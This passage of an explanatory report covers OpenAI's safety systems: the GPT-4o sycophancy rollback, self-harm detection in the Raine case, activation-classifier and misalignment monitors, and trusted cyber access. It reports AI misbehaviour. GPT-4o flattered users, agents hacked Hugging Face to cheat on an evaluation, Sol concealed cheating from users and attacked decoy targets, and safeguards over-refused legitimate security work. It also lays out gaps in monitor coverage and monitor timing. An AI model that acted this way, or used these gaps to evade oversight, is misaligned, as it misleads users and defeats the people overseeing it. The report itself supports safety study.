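4. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach high thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends the organisation a warning email.
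5. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model.

OpenAI recommends safety identifiers but does not require them. Developers have a strong reason to use them, since without them one persistent user could cause all of a developer's customers to lose the service. OpenAI also reserved the right to revoke access if it saw repeated harmful requests and the developer still declined to use identifiers.

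A person whose identifier is blocked can open a new account in the same app unless the developer prevents it. OpenAI also can't currently unblock an individual identifier, even one blocked by mistake. About a third of the safety reasoner's flags on hard cases were wrong, so the risk of mistaken blocks depends heavily on how OpenAI defines "high confidence", which it has not published.

### The GPT-4o rollback

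On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. None of the systems described above would have caught this, because the problem was the model's manner rather than prohibited content.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write responses like those that scored well. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer responses that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

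Before launch, the new version did well in tests on fixed sets of prompts, and the small share of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. No prelaunch test measured sycophancy, even though people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the new version, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

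By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its launch process. It promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, and treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional trial phase for some updates. It is hard to hold back a launch over a tester's concerns when the metrics are good and the date is close, and outsiders can't easily see whether OpenAI has kept its promise to do so. The new measurements are easier to check. On a sycophancy test where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052,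 according to OpenAI. In early comparisons on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### Users in distress

Sycophancy is most dangerous when the user is in crisis. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. The family's *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. It says that flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, but that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. It also says that the last photograph he uploaded, hours before his death, scored 0% for self-harm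 risk. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME that the family also claims OpenAI relaxed its rules on self-harm conversations in the months before he died. None of these allegations is a court finding.

OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in its court reply that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, and that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death.

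If the complaint's figures are right, they show the limits of scoring messages one at a time. A system that acted only above 90% confidence would have responded to 23 of the 377 flagged messages. The clearest warning was that flags rose roughly tenfold over four months, which a system can detect only by counting flags across conversations.

OpenAI has acknowledged part of the technical problem but has not accepted that it caused the death. In a post on the day the family sued, OpenAI said that ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many messages. It added that content sometimes got through because a classifier underestimated its severity.

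The first remedy was to change which model answers. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced in September that ChatGPT would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said testing had begun (quoted in Willison, 2025). The system routes each message separately, so the switch is temporary, and ChatGPT will tell users which model is active if they ask. OpenAI also updated how the model handles mental health conversations and estimated that answers falling short of its guidelines became 65% to 80% less common.

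OpenAI added parental controls that can alert a parent when a linked teenager's account shows signs of acute distress. Many teenagers have no linked account, however, and OpenAI (2025) described a plan to predict whether a user is under 18 and automatically give predicted minors a more protected version of ChatGPT. OpenAI was still building this system in October 2025. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made teen safety policies for other companies' apps, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard.

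In May 2026 OpenAI extended the alerts to adults. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets a user nominate a friend or relative, who must accept. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, aiming to do so in under an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message with no chat details. Human review makes sense here because a false alarm to a friend or relative is hard to take back.

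A week later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) addressed patterns that build up over time. It introduced safety summaries, short factual notes that carry safety context from one conversation to another. For example, a user might hint at suicidal thoughts on Monday, then ask about a medicine in a new chat on Thursday. The question would look harmless without the context from Monday. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and doesn't use them for general personalisation.

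In tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Within a single long conversation, the improvements were 50% and 16%. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so it is unclear how often ChatGPT still fails. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. Some therefore contain errors, which can affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations. For now the summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others, though OpenAI has said it may try similar methods in biology and cybersecurity.

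## 2026: monitoring the model's internal activity and its actions

In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

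OpenAI concluded from expert-led tests that Astra qualified. Astra built one attack that ran commands on a computer once the computer's hardened browser had opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system. Irregular, an outside evaluator, also found a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship from July. But Irregular found a lower limit to Astra's abilities. In its tests, Astra made no successful attack on a fully hardened target, according to OpenAI's system card for Astra.

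OpenAI built Astra's safeguards around two dangers. A malicious user might direct the model to attack something, so OpenAI extended the misuse monitor and the account limits. The model might also break into a system on its own initiative while doing a task that nobody meant as an attack, so OpenAI added a new misalignment monitor.

### Activation classifiers

The classifiers of earlier years scored text. An activation classifier scores a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). OpenAI introduced these classifiers with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, a cheaper model in the same family, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) sets out how they work in higher-risk uses:

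1. The classifiers score the activations while the model is writing.
2. If the pattern suggests that harmful content may be coming, the system stops sending text to the user.
3. A separate check determines whether the content really is harmful.
4. If it is, the system blocks the response. If not, the text starts flowing again.

After a false alarm at step 2, a harmless user waits briefly but still gets an answer, so OpenAI can set the classifiers to be quite sensitive.

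OpenAI does not specify the classifiers' design in the card. The simplest kind is a linear probe. It takes the list of activations *h* at some point in the network, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Training a probe means finding weights that give high scores on harmful examples and low scores on harmless ones.

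The formula also helps explain why OpenAI trains and tunes separate classifiers for each model. Suppose a model has only two activations, and a probe has weights (1.5, 0.5) and *b* = −1. If a dangerous request produces the activations (2, −1), the total is 1.5 and the score is 0.82. If a second model represents the same request with those two numbers in the opposite order, the total is −1.5 and the same probe gives a score of 0.18. Real models have thousands of activations, and a new training run can rearrange them in far more complicated ways.

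Probes are attractive because they need very little extra computation, since the model has already computed the activations. Anthropic, a rival developer, found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, while adding almost no computation. It also found that they worked well as the first stage of a two-stage system, though it wanted more testing against attackers who adapt. Other developers used probes in products before OpenAI did. By the beginning of the year, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both deployed systems that start with probes, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*.

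OpenAI also uses activation classifiers in its two-tier misuse monitor, which covers all conversations. On Sol and Terra, the first tier now combines topical classifiers based on activations with an updated version of the older classifiers. Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, has only the older kind. If any classifier flags a message, the message goes to the safety reasoner for a second check. If two classifiers each catch 90% of relevant messages and wrongly flag 1% of the rest, and their errors are independent, together they catch 99% and wrongly flag about 2%. A wrong flag only triggers the second check.

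### How the GPT-5.6 safeguards held up

OpenAI tested the whole misuse monitor on hard cases validated by experts, some from real traffic and some synthetic. It caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of those in cybersecurity. For cybersecurity, it caught 74.9% of the prompts and 79.8% of the outputs. If a flag on either one counts as a catch, checking prompts as well as outputs added less than one percentage point. The total would have been about 95% if the two checks missed cases independently, so they evidently miss mostly the same ones. OpenAI gave no precision figure for this test.

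OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, almost the same as its normal 83.6%. With the safeguards on, the rate was 10.0%, and it fell to 0% after OpenAI added further mitigations.

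That zero applies to one known attack. The UK AI Security Institute, which again had more access than a real attacker would, found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI worked to mitigate the ones it received, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

### Results for Astra

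For Astra, OpenAI put much of its effort into training the model itself to refuse. The table compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreaks resisted | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Severe biology jailbreaks resisted | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Severe biology prompts answered safely | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Harmless biology prompts not refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| SecureBio: harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
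| SecureBio: harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

The first two rows come from fixed sets of jailbreak prompts. Sol answered 94.3% of severe biology prompts safely but resisted only 10.3% of the jailbreaks, which suggests that the jailbreak set consists largely of attacks that had worked against earlier models. Astra's gains on these sets are real, but a fixed set can't measure how well the model would resist new attacks designed for it.

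SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran its own test with the safeguards in place. It counted a response as a refusal if the system blocked it or if it didn't substantively answer the request. Astra still answered about one in six of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, though such answers can vary a lot in how dangerous they are. The improvement also raised the share of harmless requests that were wrongly refused from 1% to 4.7%.

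Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, which cover both whether an attack gets past the policies and how much of its ability the model retains under the attack. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations for them.

All these tests use difficult prompts. Failures in ordinary traffic are much rarer and so harder to study. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had it rewrite the last response in a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, and estimated that about 8.6 responses in 100,000 would break the harassment policy. LASER, a method that OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes, combines simple logistic classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the most useful data for evaluation. The full name, Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively, suggests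 a loop much like the active learning of 2022, perhaps with a reasoning model doing the labellers' job. (Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.)

### Different limits for different accounts

The cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. Some of the increase is presumably attacks that older safeguards missed, and some is legitimate work. OpenAI acknowledged this problem and let users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Security staff had particular reason to complain, since testing a company's defences involves many of the same steps as attacking them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading labs' models.

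In response, OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it can switch on for accounts it judges to be higher risk. Under that boundary, the model refuses most dual-use cyber requests that it would normally allow. OpenAI also considers more context when monitoring these accounts, because a user can split an attack into steps that each look permissible and spread them across several conversations.

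OpenAI gives vetted users looser limits through trusted access. The trusted access programme for cybersecurity, Daybreak, has two tiers. In *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, OpenAI recommends the first, Daybreak Blue, to most defenders for work such as finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware and checking patches. The second, Daybreak Red, gives access to models trained specially for security research, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber in August.

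Astra will do far more security work with Daybreak Blue than under standard safeguards. A defender who finds a flaw often needs a proof of concept, a small working exploit that confirms the flaw is real and helps the defender decide how urgently to fix it. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For cyber red-teaming, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. An unvetted security researcher, who has only standard access, therefore gets very little help from Astra with either task.

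Axios described Daybreak Blue as access to GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. But according to OpenAI's Astra card, trusted access does not remove monitoring or permit the highest-risk kinds of help. In a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of them, even with Daybreak Blue.

Trusted access moves some of the risk from the model to the vetting of users. The threats OpenAI lists include a criminal taking over a defender's account and gaining its permissions, and a real defender using the model on systems outside the approved scope. Individual members must turn on extra account security to use Daybreak Blue; otherwise they will get standard access. The equivalent biology programme is open only to organisations, and OpenAI checks their institutional standing and intended use.

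OpenAI now has several options short of banning a user. It can add monitoring, tighten blocking, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or remove only the advanced biology or cyber capabilities. It calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" because useful defensive work can trigger the same flags as an attack.

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a graduated approach to child sexual abuse material. People who try to find such material through ChatGPT see a warning about the consequences and are directed to specialist help. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, and that repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure, or a report to the authorities. OpenAI also joined Lantern, a programme for sharing signals about child exploitation between companies, which may help with offenders who move between platforms.

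The image classifier that OpenAI released on the same day includes a signal for whether an image may be AI-generated. In early results from partners, reviewers at fal, a company that hosts image models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images, and one in four flagged cases at invideo AI led to a ban. The two companies measured different things on different traffic, so their figures can't be directly compared. The classifier's model card is on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* hub, where the company publishes its system cards and their updates. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that organisations need precision and recall figures like those in the card to set their thresholds and plan human review.

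### The Hugging Face incident

These account limits don't help when the model itself causes the trouble. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation, according to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). The evaluation, ExploitGym, required agents to develop exploits, and they used those skills against Hugging Face's systems.

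OpenAI was already monitoring its internal coding agents and largest training runs, but not every run in which a model could use tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused some training for two weeks, isolated its research systems more strictly, and extended the monitoring.

OpenAI later said retrospective testing showed that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident, but it didn't describe the tests in that announcement. If the claim is right, the safeguards would have worked but weren't running where the agents were, and a company's own research systems can be less protected than its products.

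OpenAI then built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, adding decoy targets that a model could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without production safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, though OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about.

### The misalignment monitor

With Astra, OpenAI began monitoring customers' agents with the kind of monitor it uses internally. The misalignment monitor reads the messages going in and out, each step the agent takes, and the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before and between actions). Its purpose is to catch an agent that oversteps what the user wanted, for example by sending sensitive data somewhere without permission or deleting files the user never mentioned.

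Reading the model's reasoning helps monitors because an action can look innocent by itself. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors that saw only the model's actions were much less reliable than monitors that also read its reasoning. In its reasoning, Sol often described a strategy as cheating, then played it down or left it out when it reported to the user. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's.

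The monitor runs alongside the agent, so the agent doesn't have to wait for approval before each step. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and a few seconds' delay on each would add up. But the agent keeps working during the check. If it acts every two seconds and a check takes ten, it can complete about five more actions before the monitor responds, and one of those could be the deletion the monitor is meant to prevent.

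When the monitor detects a potentially severe problem, it can pause or end the conversation automatically. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to read an explanation, review what the agent did, and decide whether to continue while the monitor keeps running. An API task that the monitor stops can't be resumed. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI warns that the system will sometimes stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

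Coverage depends on how a developer connects to the model. OpenAI's launch summary describes monitoring on "all tool-using inference" in Astra's external deployment, but the system card makes an exception for Chat Completions, an OpenAI API interface where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. Monitoring is also limited for requests through the newer Responses API that carry neither a persistent chain of thought nor a continuous connection. The monitor can check each of these requests and send an alert, but it can't link them into one history or pause the task. This would make it harder to catch an agent that did something harmful in many small steps. OpenAI acknowledges that even with full coverage, the monitor may miss misaligned behaviour or respond too late.

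The internal version has more stages. Activation classifiers check every token the model produces and pass concerns to increasingly powerful automated investigators. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent that can act every few seconds could take many actions in that hour, so isolating the research systems still matters.

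OpenAI estimated in August that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models, though the amount varies widely between workloads. That may help explain why the external monitor doesn't cover every model. OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both rated High rather than Critical in cybersecurity, with the GPT-5.6 safeguards, which predate the misalignment monitor.
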